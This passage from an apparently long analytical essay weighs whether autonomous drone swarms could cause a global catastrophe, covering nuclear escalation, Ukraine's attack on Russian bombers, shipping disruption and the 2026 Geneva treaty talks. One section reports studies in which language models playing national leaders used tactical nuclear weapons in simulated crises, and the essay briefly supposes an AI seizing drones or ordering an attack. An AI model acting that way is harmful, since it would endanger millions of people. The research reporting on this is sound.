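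Bogosian also doubts that banning autonomous weapons would slow a race to build AGI. He argues that AI has so many civilian uses that closing one or two areas would make little difference, and that companies and universities, not armies, do the leading research. A commenter worried that states will find it harder to share information and cooperate on safety as AI becomes more important to their armies. Bogosian replied that keeping warship designs secret doesn't make cruise liners less safe. He also cited a model in which uncertainty about rivals' progress makes an AI race safer.

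The comparison with ships is less convincing now. A navy doesn't ask a cruise company for its liners, but the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for restricting its use of Claude. The commenter was right that military demand can affect how companies develop and control models that everyone else uses too.

Bogosian also saw a benefit in military AI. He expected armies to set the strictest requirements for safety and ethics because their machines kill people. He wanted AI safety researchers to help develop these standards instead of opposing the weapons. His hope is reasonable, but the audit of Pentagon AI projects found that practice can fall short of the department's own principles.

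Aguirre disputes that the problem is a low priority, arguing that it is serious, neglected and fairly tractable. In 2020 only a few organisations worked on it, and few companies made money from the weapons that a treaty might ban. He also thinks that agreeing on limits would be good practice for governing AGI. The Pentagon is now seeking nearly $55 billion for autonomous warfare, so companies are likely to start opposing a treaty.

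How much effort autonomous weapons deserve depends partly on when AGI arrives. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, a campaign that needs ten years to produce a treaty will probably finish too late to make a difference. Someone who could work on either problem should then usually choose AI safety. If AGI arrives in 2050, there may be two decades in which people could misuse cheap swarms without any help from AGI, and the campaign looks much more valuable. Many people can't easily switch between the two problems, though, and an arms control diplomat might not be much use in an AI laboratory.

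### Whether AGI has to come late

Drones could contribute to a catastrophe whether AGI comes early or late. Armies already own millions of them, and a war between nuclear powers could break out in 2027 even if AGI had not arrived by then.

Swarms could more easily be the sole cause of a million deaths if AGI arrives late, but it doesn't have to. A state with suitable factories might need only a year or two to build enough drones. Its leaders could then order an attack even after AGI arrived, unless somebody used AGI to stop them. If an AI gave the order, drones would no longer be the sole cause, though they could still do all of the killing.

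Turchin's condition that AGI be delayed long enough is close to necessary for drones alone to cause human extinction. At ordinary rates of growth, factories would need many years to make enough drones, and if AGI sped up the work, drones would not be the only cause. His estimate of 1% should therefore fall if the recent forecasts are right. In the earlier example, which gave each of his four conditions a 32% chance, cutting the chance of a long enough delay to 10% would lower the total to about 0.3%. The overall risk to humanity would fall by less, because an AI that seized the same drones could kill some of the same people.

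## How drones could contribute to a war that ends in collapse

Even if drones killed few people directly, they could contribute to a global catastrophe by making governments more likely to use existing nuclear weapons, which could kill hundreds of millions of people. They could also make a catastrophe worse by cutting off the fuel, food and transport that survivors would need.

### Whether drones make wars more frequent

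A government that sends soldiers into danger risks having them killed or captured and angering voters. Drones remove most of that risk, so leaders may use force in disputes where they otherwise wouldn't. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites earlier studies which found that American presidents, national security officials and the public were all more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft.

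Aguirre also expects autonomous weapons to upset the balance of power. The strongest militaries owe their advantage to decades of spending on equipment and training, and a weapon that improves as fast as software could cancel much of that advantage. Turchin worries that a nuclear power that has fallen behind might attack first, for fear that a rival would use drones to destroy its nuclear forces.

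To show how much is at stake, Aguirre estimates how many deaths autonomous weapons would cause if they made nuclear war slightly more likely:

additional expected deaths = chance of nuclear war × relative increase × deaths in the war

He puts the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades at between 0.5% and 20%. He assumes that autonomous weapons raise that chance by a tenth, for example from 5% to 5.5%, and that the war would kill between one billion and seven billion people in its first year. This gives a low estimate of 500,000 deaths (0.005 × 0.1 × 1 billion) and a high estimate of 140 million (0.2 × 0.1 × 7 billion), which he rounds up to 150 million. These are averages over all possible outcomes, and on his figures the most likely outcome is still that no nuclear war occurs.

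Aguirre gives no evidence for the 10% increase, and the estimated death toll is proportional to it. If the increase were 1%, the range would be 50,000 to 14 million deaths. If drones made nuclear war 10% less likely, they would save between 500,000 and 140 million lives. The assumption would also be almost impossible to check against history, because a rise from 5% to 5.5% means one extra nuclear war in every 200 periods of several decades.

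The calculation works better for Aguirre's narrower purpose, which was to answer people who support autonomous weapons because they would save soldiers' lives. If the weapons saved all 50,000 soldiers who would otherwise die in a war, and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, an increase of one in 20,000 in the chance of nuclear war would cancel the benefit. Aguirre assumed that at most tens of thousands of soldiers would die, and the war in Ukraine has been much deadlier. But even if the weapons saved 500,000 soldiers, an increase of one in 2,000 would cancel the benefit. His argument therefore works with an increase far smaller than 10%, but only if autonomous weapons make nuclear war more likely.

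### Whether losing a drone provokes less retaliation

Drones might make confrontations more common but less dangerous. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran shot down a $130 million American naval drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike. President Trump said that having somebody on board would have made "a big, big difference".

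These incidents differed in other ways too, so Lin-Greenberg tested the idea with wargames. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory, and each team had half an hour to plan a response for an American commander. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and three that it was a crewed plane and all four people on board had died.

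None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed military strikes. They preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force near the border, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew proposed strikes, and two also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

Seven teams is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be a coincidence. If three teams would have proposed strikes whichever type of aircraft was lost, the chance that they would be the same three that lost a crew is one in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers about a similar incident. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

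The wargames tested only how Americans with military experience respond to losing an unarmed, remotely piloted drone. No opposing team could strike back, and elected leaders might care more about public anger than the participants did. Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that states may shoot down more drones if they expect little retaliation. After enough losses, the state that owns the drones might respond with force.

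The results also concern only the side that loses a drone. We can't infer from the wargames that a country would show any restraint after a drone killed its soldiers or civilians. This matters because the drones in this debate are weapons, unlike the Predator in the scenario.

In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. In a talk about the book, reported by the Pardee School under the same title, he described the increase in conflict as moral hazard, because leaders take more risks when they have less to lose.

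The overall risk of a major war depends on how much drones change the frequency of confrontations and the chance that each one becomes a major war. If drones make confrontations 50% more frequent but each is 40% less likely to become a major war, the overall risk falls by 10% (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). If each is only 20% less likely to do so, the risk rises by 20% (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). Nobody has measured either effect well enough to choose between these cases, so we don't know whether Aguirre's 10% should be an increase or a decrease.

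### Whether machines could escalate before people can stop them

Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour to talk and decide against war, but people might have less time when autonomous weapons fight one another.

Aguirre argues that this danger will grow as the weapons improve. A commander wants to know how his own weapons will behave, but an enemy who can predict them can defeat them. Armies will therefore want flexible, unpredictable weapons, which their own commanders will find harder to understand. Each side will also try to react faster than the other. Aguirre expects the resulting fighting to be unpredictable and too fast for anyone to intervene.

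The speed of autonomous weapons is dangerous mainly when their rules allow each response to be larger than the last. Suppose two opposing systems take turns, with one response every ten seconds, and people need ten minutes to understand what is happening and stop it. That leaves time for 60 responses. If each is 10% larger than the one before, the last will be about 300 times as large as the original attack (1.1⁶⁰ ≈ 304). If each is 10% smaller, the fighting will almost have stopped before anyone intervenes.

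There is a little experimental evidence that speed can cause escalation. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve. An enemy might back down if it believed that nobody could hold the weapons back, but if both sides made this threat, neither could easily stop.

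RAND's team also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. Crewed systems might also deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. This fits Lin-Greenberg's results, since a state that would not go to war over a lost drone can't easily use the drone to show that it would fight.

RAND calls the report exploratory, and a single wargame can show that something is possible but not how often it would happen. RAND's result also doesn't contradict Lin-Greenberg's findings, because people in his wargames decided how to respond to the loss of one machine, while RAND studied what could happen when machines made some of the decisions.

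A fast clash between drones would have to escalate much further to become a nuclear war. The drones can only use weapons already within range, so the fighting may stop when those run out. Political leaders would then have to choose whether to send more forces, attack the enemy's territory or use nuclear weapons, and could take hours or days to decide. But they would be doing this after heavy losses, and might not know whether the enemy had ordered the attack or its software had malfunctioned.

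They might also ask AI systems for advice. The researcher Kenneth Payne found that language models playing the leaders of nuclear powers used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of simulated crises. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a different result from tests involving a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. When the models set their own goals, they avoided war, even after Red received additional tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

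League and Dawson ran each test only a few times. Their models could also make any move, whereas Payne's chose from a list, so it is unclear which difference mattered. If the explicit goal was responsible, an army could reduce the danger by choosing its AI's goals carefully. That would be difficult in a real war, when every government wants to win.

### Ukraine's attack on Russia's nuclear bombers

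Drones can also threaten nuclear forces directly. A government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack has a reason to use them early, or at least to keep them ready for immediate launch. Either policy would make a mistake more dangerous.

The best evidence comes from Ukraine's "Spider web" attack on June 1, 2025. Ukraine's security service said it had launched 117 drones from containers inside Russia against at least five airfields, Fakti.bg reports. The targets included nuclear-capable bombers that Russia was using to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine.

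Ukraine initially claimed to have destroyed 41 strategic bombers. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed ten or 11 of them, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, puts the likely losses at seven Tu-95MS strategic bombers, four medium-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports 15 destroyed aircraft confirmed by satellite images, and up to 23 in drone footage. The true number is therefore probably between a quarter and a little over half of Ukraine's claim. If Liang's total of 12 is right, Ukraine still used only about ten drones for each aircraft destroyed.

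Russia's defence ministry said its air defences had repelled the attack in three regions and acknowledged damage to aircraft in two others. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025) concludes that attacks like this will not provoke a nuclear response in a local conventional war. Starchak points out that Russia's nuclear doctrine is aimed at the United States, and that Russia's strategic bombers have in practice become conventional weapons.

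The attack also did little damage to Russia's ability to retaliate against a nuclear strike. By Starchak's figures, Russia had between 60 and 73 strategic bombers at the start of 2025, and bombers made up 12–13% of the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry its nuclear weapons. Losing seven bombers therefore reduced the total number of these carriers by less than 2%.

This is reassuring, but it is only one case. Even if each such attack had a 5% chance of provoking a nuclear response, a single attack would probably pass without one. Ten attacks would have a 40% chance of provoking at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The circumstances were also unusually favourable. Russia knew who had attacked it, Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, and nearly all of Russia's nuclear forces were intact. The same attack would be much more dangerous during a crisis between Russia and the United States, especially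 if Russia thought that American missiles would follow.

The attack may also have had slower effects. Starchak warns that Russia could make up for its lost bombers by strengthening other parts of its nuclear forces. Inspections under New START, the treaty that limited Russian and American strategic weapons, had already stopped, so the United States would have to guess how far this build-up had gone. It might respond by expanding its own forces.

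He also asks how a government could identify the attacker if nobody claimed responsibility. Ukraine announced what it had done, but a third country might attack in secret and hope that two nuclear powers would blame each other. Turchin similarly worries that anonymous drone attacks could start a world war. A nuclear missile launch is much easier to trace than a drone released from a container near its target.

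This is one of the clearest ways drones add to the danger from existing weapons. Before, a state usually needed long-range missiles or aircraft to destroy bombers thousands of kilometres away, and relatively few states had them. Ukraine did it with small drones after preparing for a year and a half. Russia could protect its aircraft better by building solid shelters, so the vulnerability need not last. But Starchak reports that Russian officials had discussed shelters since 2022 without building any, partly because they assumed nobody would dare attack their nuclear forces.

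### Why the link to nuclear weapons may be the larger danger

Maas and colleagues think the combination of military AI and nuclear weapons has a much higher potential for global catastrophe than swarms alone, mainly because of the scale of nuclear war. By one estimate, the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies.

Many more people could die of hunger, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the climate. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that even a limited nuclear war could reduce American and Chinese maize and wheat harvests by about 20–40% for five years and put as many as two billion people at risk of starvation. Some scientists dispute the climate models behind such estimates. But even if the models overestimate deaths a hundredfold, such a war could still kill millions.

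They describe six ways in which military AI could make nuclear war more likely:

- An AI system could choose nuclear targets or even authorise a launch.
- AI could speed up a conventional war and leave leaders less time to think.
- AI could fail in a system that nuclear forces depend on, even if it has no role in launching weapons.
- False information made with AI could mislead leaders during a crisis.
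- AI could help hackers to disrupt the systems that control nuclear weapons.
- AI and autonomous vehicles could find nuclear forces that a state had counted on keeping hidden.

Most of this list has little to do with drones, so only some of the reasons to worry about military AI apply to them. Their clearest role is in searching for hidden nuclear forces. A nuclear-armed submarine deters an attack because an enemy can't find and destroy it first. If cheap naval drones could follow a country's submarines, that country might fear losing the submarines at the start of a war. Even if the drones were only gathering information, their presence could look like preparation for an attack.

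Fast fighting between drones could also give leaders less time to decide, and the automated systems that warn them of an attack may make the problem worse. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) explains that if sensors detected a missile launch over the Korean Peninsula, the warning would probably pass through several automated stages before reaching a person. Each stage speeds up the warning but also gives an attacker another system to disrupt. If drones damaged some of the sensors at the same time, leaders would have to decide quickly with worse information.

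People still make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, which is the best protection against these risks. Maas and colleagues report that few states seem seriously interested in letting machines launch them. Even Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to retaliate almost automatically if the leadership was dead, included a few human operators. But a person with only a few minutes to respond to a false warning may do little better than a machine.

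### Energy, food and shipping

A war can kill people far from the fighting by cutting off fuel or food. In the 2026 war with Iran, this danger centred on the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf. Tankers normally carry roughly a fifth of the world's oil through it.

Drones can disrupt shipping without sinking many ships. Suppose a tanker and its cargo are worth $250 million, and each voyage has a 1% chance of ending in their loss. The owner would lose an average of $2.5 million per voyage, and the crew may refuse to sail. If the voyage would normally earn $1 million, the ship will stay in port unless customers pay far more or a government covers the risk. A defence that protects 99 ships out of 100 might therefore fail to keep the route open.

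Drones are also cheap enough for a poor state to threaten trade for a long time, which is true of few other weapons. Launching ten $35,000 drones a day would cost about $128 million a year, roughly half the value of that one tanker and its cargo.

Other weapons can also disrupt shipping. Iran used missiles as well as drones, and navies have closed shipping routes with mines for more than a century. The rise in oil prices during a war is therefore a poor measure of what drones contributed. To measure that, we would need to know how much traffic Iran would have stopped without drones.

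Even a complete closure would not come close to causing the collapse of civilisation. If no oil passed through the strait for three months and nothing replaced it, the world would lose about 5% of a year's supply (20% of its oil for a quarter of the year). Governments could release oil from their reserves, and some producers could export by other routes. People would also drive less before farmers ran out of fuel. The result could be a severe recession, and poor countries that import both fuel and food would suffer most. Some people there would probably die as a result, but that isn't enough to conclude that a million would.

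Maas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about drone attacks on essential infrastructure in general. They think the effects could spread across a region or even the world. But they doubt such attacks would need autonomous weapons and are unsure whether the deaths would reach their threshold of one million.

The danger would be much greater if several supplies failed at once. A country that runs short of fuel or has a bad harvest can usually still import food. A world war could stop that trade, destroy reserves and keep navies too busy to escort merchant ships. Drones would then worsen an existing catastrophe.

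### Turchin's compound catastrophe

Turchin describes a world war in the 2020s or 2030s in which states would fight for control of the whole planet. He expects the combination of weapons to be very deadly because each kind would reach different people. Nuclear weapons would destroy cities and bunkers, disease could spread to remote places, and drones could attack people who were scattered or only lightly protected.

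Turchin's argument depends on how much the groups of survivors overlap. Suppose, as an extreme example, that each of three weapons alone would leave one person in ten alive. If the survivors of each were a random tenth of humanity, only one person in 1,000 would survive all three, or about eight million people. If the same people in remote places survived every weapon, about 800 million would be left. Turchin is right that combining weapons could be far worse if each killed people the others missed.

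Drones seem to be the weakest part of this combination. Small drones can't fly far, so the people hardest to reach with other weapons would often be hard to reach with drones too. Drones would also kill relatively few people. Even a million deaths from drones would be 0.1% of the one billion deaths at the low end of Aguirre's range for a nuclear war.

Drones might do more harm by preventing recovery. Turchin compares them to landmines, which keep killing civilians for decades after a war, but drones can also move and look for new victims. If people were afraid to work in the fields, repair power lines or deliver food, many could die without a drone ever attacking them. However, drones depend on fresh supplies and on people to launch them, so if factories and trade had collapsed, the threat would probably fade much sooner than the threat from mines.

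The historical evidence on collapse is mixed. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, yet most European states survived. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, and Germany and Japan were rich again within a few decades. These cases suggest societies can recover from enormous numbers of deaths.

These cases are less reassuring about a modern world war. Most medieval Europeans grew food near their homes, but modern cities depend on fuel, electricity and distant farms. Germany and Japan also received help from the United States, whose factories and farmland had largely escaped the fighting. In the war Turchin describes, the countries most able to help would probably be among the main targets.

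Maas and colleagues mention analyses suggesting that humanity might survive even if a nuclear war killed more than 90% of people. Critics reply that the survivors could still slowly die out, or recover with much worse prospects. The evidence supports Turchin's idea that losing several essential systems at once is much worse than losing one, but without a comparable case to study, we have no good way to estimate how likely a permanent collapse would be.

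It gives even less reason to think that drones would decide the outcome of a large nuclear war once it had begun. They could matter much more beforehand. Even ten drones might be enough to start a war that would otherwise not have happened, either by attacking nuclear bombers or through a clash that led one government to believe a larger attack was coming.

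## Whether a treaty could rule the danger out

Governments could reduce the danger from drone swarms by agreeing not to build or use them. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, but in November 2026 they again did not start negotiating a binding treaty. They will spend two more years writing rules, and they have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The rules mostly cover how armies use autonomous weapons, so a government could follow them and still stockpile millions of drones.

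### What states agreed in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. Members can add a protocol on a particular kind of weapon, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. Members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol.

A group of government experts met for 30 days over three years to draw up "elements" of a possible agreement, and adopted them by consensus on September 4. A week later, their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called this "a monumental result", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The elements include a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which members had failed to agree on for years. The definition closely resembles the Pentagon's and the Red Cross's, and excludes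 cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese article that draws on the conference documents.

Under the elements, states should keep these weapons under responsible human command. They should set suitable limits on target types and on the scale, duration and area of operations, and should be able to stop or disable the weapons where feasible. People can't shift responsibility for using the weapons to a machine.

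Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changing several widely supported provisions in earlier drafts. The final text no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, or whether they are predictable, reliable and traceable. It also now covers only humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict, instead of all international law.

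The convention's Seventh Review Conference met from November 16 until the early hours of November 21 to decide what the experts should do next. 日本時事新聞 compares the main proposals with the decision:

| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| **Austria, Brazil and five other states** | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
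| **Proposal in the conference papers** | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| **Decision** | A text of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

States agreed to "develop" a text because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The experts will recommend in 2028 whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol. That recommendation also needs consensus, so the governments that resisted a treaty in 2026 can block one in 2028.

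Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to finish one by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". A diplomat from a country that wants new law found the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse, the Greek outlet Infocom reports. Russian objections over procedure had already caused some formal sessions to be cancelled.

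### Who wants a treaty and who resists one

Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Support was even wider in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which decides by majority and voted 163 to 5 on October 29 for a resolution urging the convention's members to negotiate an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China and eight other states abstained.

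Supporters of a treaty argue that experts have talked for long enough. Austria told the preparatory meeting that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes, and that countries might otherwise interpret the law differently. New Zealand said a binding agreement would set common obligations and make countries more likely to obey humanitarian law.

Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It says that existing law already applies, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States also argues that autonomy can protect civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. It prefers a non-binding text because governments could apply it without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changes. India worries that rules could stigmatise the technology and hold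 back legitimate research.

The American point about revision is reasonable, since a definition that fits today's drones may not fit those of 2035. But a government can easily drop a non-binding rule when it becomes inconvenient, and is most likely to do so in the kind of war that could lead to a catastrophe. The claim that more accurate drones protect civilians holds only if their users want to spare civilians, and the Russian pilots in Kherson could see the people they attacked.

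Singapore, which shares the hope for binding rules, raised an objection that matters more for catastrophic risk. It told the meeting that a treaty would hardly be effective unless the states most able to develop and operate autonomous weapons joined. If a hundred countries without large drone industries signed a treaty, the number of drones in the world would barely change.

Ukraine's position is more encouraging. Its army depends heavily on drones, yet the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing The Guardian, lists it among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one. But it is easy to be open to a protocol before anyone has written it, and Ukraine might object to terms that took away weapons it was using.

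### Whether these rules would prevent a catastrophe

The agreed elements contain no known limit on how many autonomous weapons a state may own. Under them, a state should limit the scale of each operation, but without a number its commanders could decide that 100,000 drones was a suitable scale. The text also no longer covers design and development, so a government could build 20 million autonomous drones, keep them under human command and comply with the rules until it attacked.

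The definition also leaves out piloted drones and those that home in on a target a person has chosen. This makes sense for rules about human control, but most of the millions of drones that armies now buy fall into these groups. New software could make some of them autonomous.

A requirement for human control would not necessarily limit the size of an attack. Italy told the preparatory meeting that the elements allow people to exercise control directly or indirectly, so a person might not have to approve each strike. Even if each strike did need a person's approval, fewer than 10,000 people could approve a million strikes in an hour. They might refuse, which is a real safeguard, but a government could choose people who would not.

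Killing civilians on purpose is already illegal, and another rule about how to use drones is unlikely to stop a leader willing to order a massacre. Rules about possession could do more, because other states might discover a violation before anyone died. Those states could then threaten sanctions, build interceptors or prepare shelters.

Limiting the text to humanitarian law leaves another gap. That law covers civil wars and wars between states, but it generally doesn't apply when a government represses its own people outside an armed conflict. Human rights law does apply then, and the earlier wording would have included it because it referred to all international law.

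The elements would help more against accidental escalation. In the earlier example of two autonomous systems trading ever larger attacks, the attacks grew about 300-fold in the ten minutes before people intervened. If commanders could stop their systems within one minute, the attacks would less than double in size (1.1⁶ ≈ 1.8). But states only have to make this possible "where feasible", and a commander can't recall a drone whose radio link is jammed.

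### Stricter limits

In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would exclude a house, which becomes a military target only if soldiers use it. Under these rules, an autonomous drone could seek out and attack tanks but not people.

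This proposal comes closest to covering the weapon that worries Aguirre and Choussat. If armies didn't mass-produce drones that hunt people, terrorists would be less likely to obtain them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that such weapons could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. The proposal's weakness is that a drone able to recognise a tank may need only different software to recognise a person.

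Kallenborn's proposal to treat large armed swarms as weapons of mass destruction would add a threshold based on the number of drones. The threshold would have to apply to a state's whole force, because otherwise a state could divide 20 million drones into swarms just below it.

The researchers Jürgen Altmann and Dieter Suter favour limits on small armed aircraft, which would not require a definition of autonomy. If each state could keep 100,000 small armed drones and one in 20 killed one person, a state that used all of them would kill 5,000 people. Killing a million would take 200 such forces. A cap like this would come close to ruling out swarms as the sole cause of a global catastrophe.

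A cap of 100,000 drones would also be extremely hard to negotiate. Even by the low estimates, Ukraine and Russia together make that many in about six days, and neither is likely to accept such a limit while drones cause most of the casualties in their war. A higher cap would be easier to accept but less useful. If each state were allowed ten million drones, two states could still kill a million people between them.

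Governments could also restrict exports of motors, batteries and small computers without waiting for 128 states to agree. These controls could slow most countries but not China, and they would be hard to enforce because civilian drones use the same parts.

### How inspectors could check

A piloted drone and an autonomous one can have the same body, motors and camera, so inspectors would need to examine the software to tell them apart. Armies keep that software secret because an enemy could use it to learn how to defeat the drone.

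Inspectors with enough access would not have to examine every drone. If 1% of a large stockpile ran banned software, testing 300 drones chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that did (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). However, the owner could install the software after the inspectors left. If each update took one minute, 10,000 technicians could update 20 million drones in about 33 hours of work each.

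Many cheap piloted drones don't carry a computer powerful enough for this. Their owner would first have to buy and fit millions of computer modules, which other countries might notice. But armies have a legitimate use for such modules, which can keep a drone on a target its pilot has chosen. If states allowed this kind of guidance, as the September definition seems to, they would also allow much of the hardware an autonomous drone needs.

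Investigators could learn more after an attack. Flight records might show whether a person chose the target, and wreckage can contain readable software, as it did after the Russian strike in August. The deleted references to traceability, whose removal Brazil complained about at the preparatory meeting, could have supported rules on keeping such records. Records would help to punish illegal attacks, but they would come too late for the victims of a mass killing.

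The size of a drone force able to cause a global catastrophe would help inspectors detect it. They could miss 500 illegal drones, but that few would not threaten the world. A force large enough to do so would need factories, depots and deliveries of parts, which inspectors could monitor without reading any software. This monitoring would work well under a cap on all small armed drones. If a treaty limited only autonomous ones, the owner could claim that every drone in the depot had a human pilot.

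A treaty that limited the total number of these weapons would be fairly easy to check, but it would take away weapons that armies depend on. Armies could more easily accept a ban on software that hunts people, though inspectors would find that much harder to check.

### What earlier bans suggest

States banned blinding lasers under the same convention in 1995, before any army was known to have used them widely in war. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the protocol, which forbids the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies kept the lasers they used for measuring distances and guiding bombs. A ban on drones that hunt people could similarly forbid one use of a technology and allow the others.

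The protocol banning blinding lasers has no inspection system, but this matters less because armies never came to depend on those weapons. Armies have more reason to want autonomous drones, and both sides in Ukraine are already testing them in combat, so it is probably too late to ban them before anyone wants them.

The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines is a better model for getting around a veto. Members of the convention failed to agree on a complete ban in 1996, so Canada and other supporters negotiated one outside the convention in about a year. More than 160 states joined, and they destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. Unlike the September elements, the treaty bans production and possession as well as use.

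The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left, citing the threat from Russia. Infocom reports that some observers and former military officers want states to be ready to move the talks on autonomous weapons outside the convention, as happened with landmines. South Africa warned the preparatory meeting that this could deepen divisions. A separate treaty might discourage many countries from buying drones that hunt people. But the landmine treaty's record gives little reason to expect that the largest military powers would join, or that members would stay once they felt threatened.

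The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is the best precedent for verification. It defines a weapon partly by its intended purpose, because a chemical such as chlorine can disinfect drinking water or kill soldiers. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories, and international inspectors check them. By 2023 members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. States could likewise let companies make drones for farming and filming while requiring them to report large orders and accept inspections.

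Chemical inspectors, however, can identify a nerve agent from a sample, while a software update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous. Most armies had also come to see chemical weapons as of little use in battle, so giving them up was easier than giving up drones would be. Even with those advantages, the Chemical Weapons Convention did not stop Syrian government forces from using chemical weapons after the country joined in 2013.

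### Practice for governing AGI

Aguirre sees an agreement on autonomous weapons as practice for governing AGI. In both cases, governments would have to define a technology that changes quickly and restrain rivals who fear falling behind. Designing inspections for military software and learning how much access armies would tolerate would help prepare officials for the much harder problem of governing AGI.

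The September text offers modest support for this. Russia, the United States, China and more than 100 other states agreed on a definition, which is a necessary step towards any treaty. But they did so partly by deleting the provisions that would have restricted them most, and they have no practice yet in verifying or enforcing anything.

Failure would also set a precedent. If states spent 15 years discussing autonomous weapons and ended with a text that the main military powers ignored, opponents of limits on AGI could cite it as proof that such agreements don't work. A treaty that many states signed and then secretly broke might do more damage, because governments would be less willing to trust the next one.

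The success or failure of a drone treaty would be weak evidence about whether AGI could be controlled, because the two technologies are hard to control for different reasons. Drone software can run on a small, cheap computer, and many companies can build the drones. Companies train the most capable AI systems in relatively few, very large data centres, which outsiders can find more easily. Inspections might therefore work for AGI even if they failed for drones.

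The practice may also come too late. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as forecast, governments will have to make their first important decisions about AGI while the experts in Geneva are still drafting rules for autonomous weapons.
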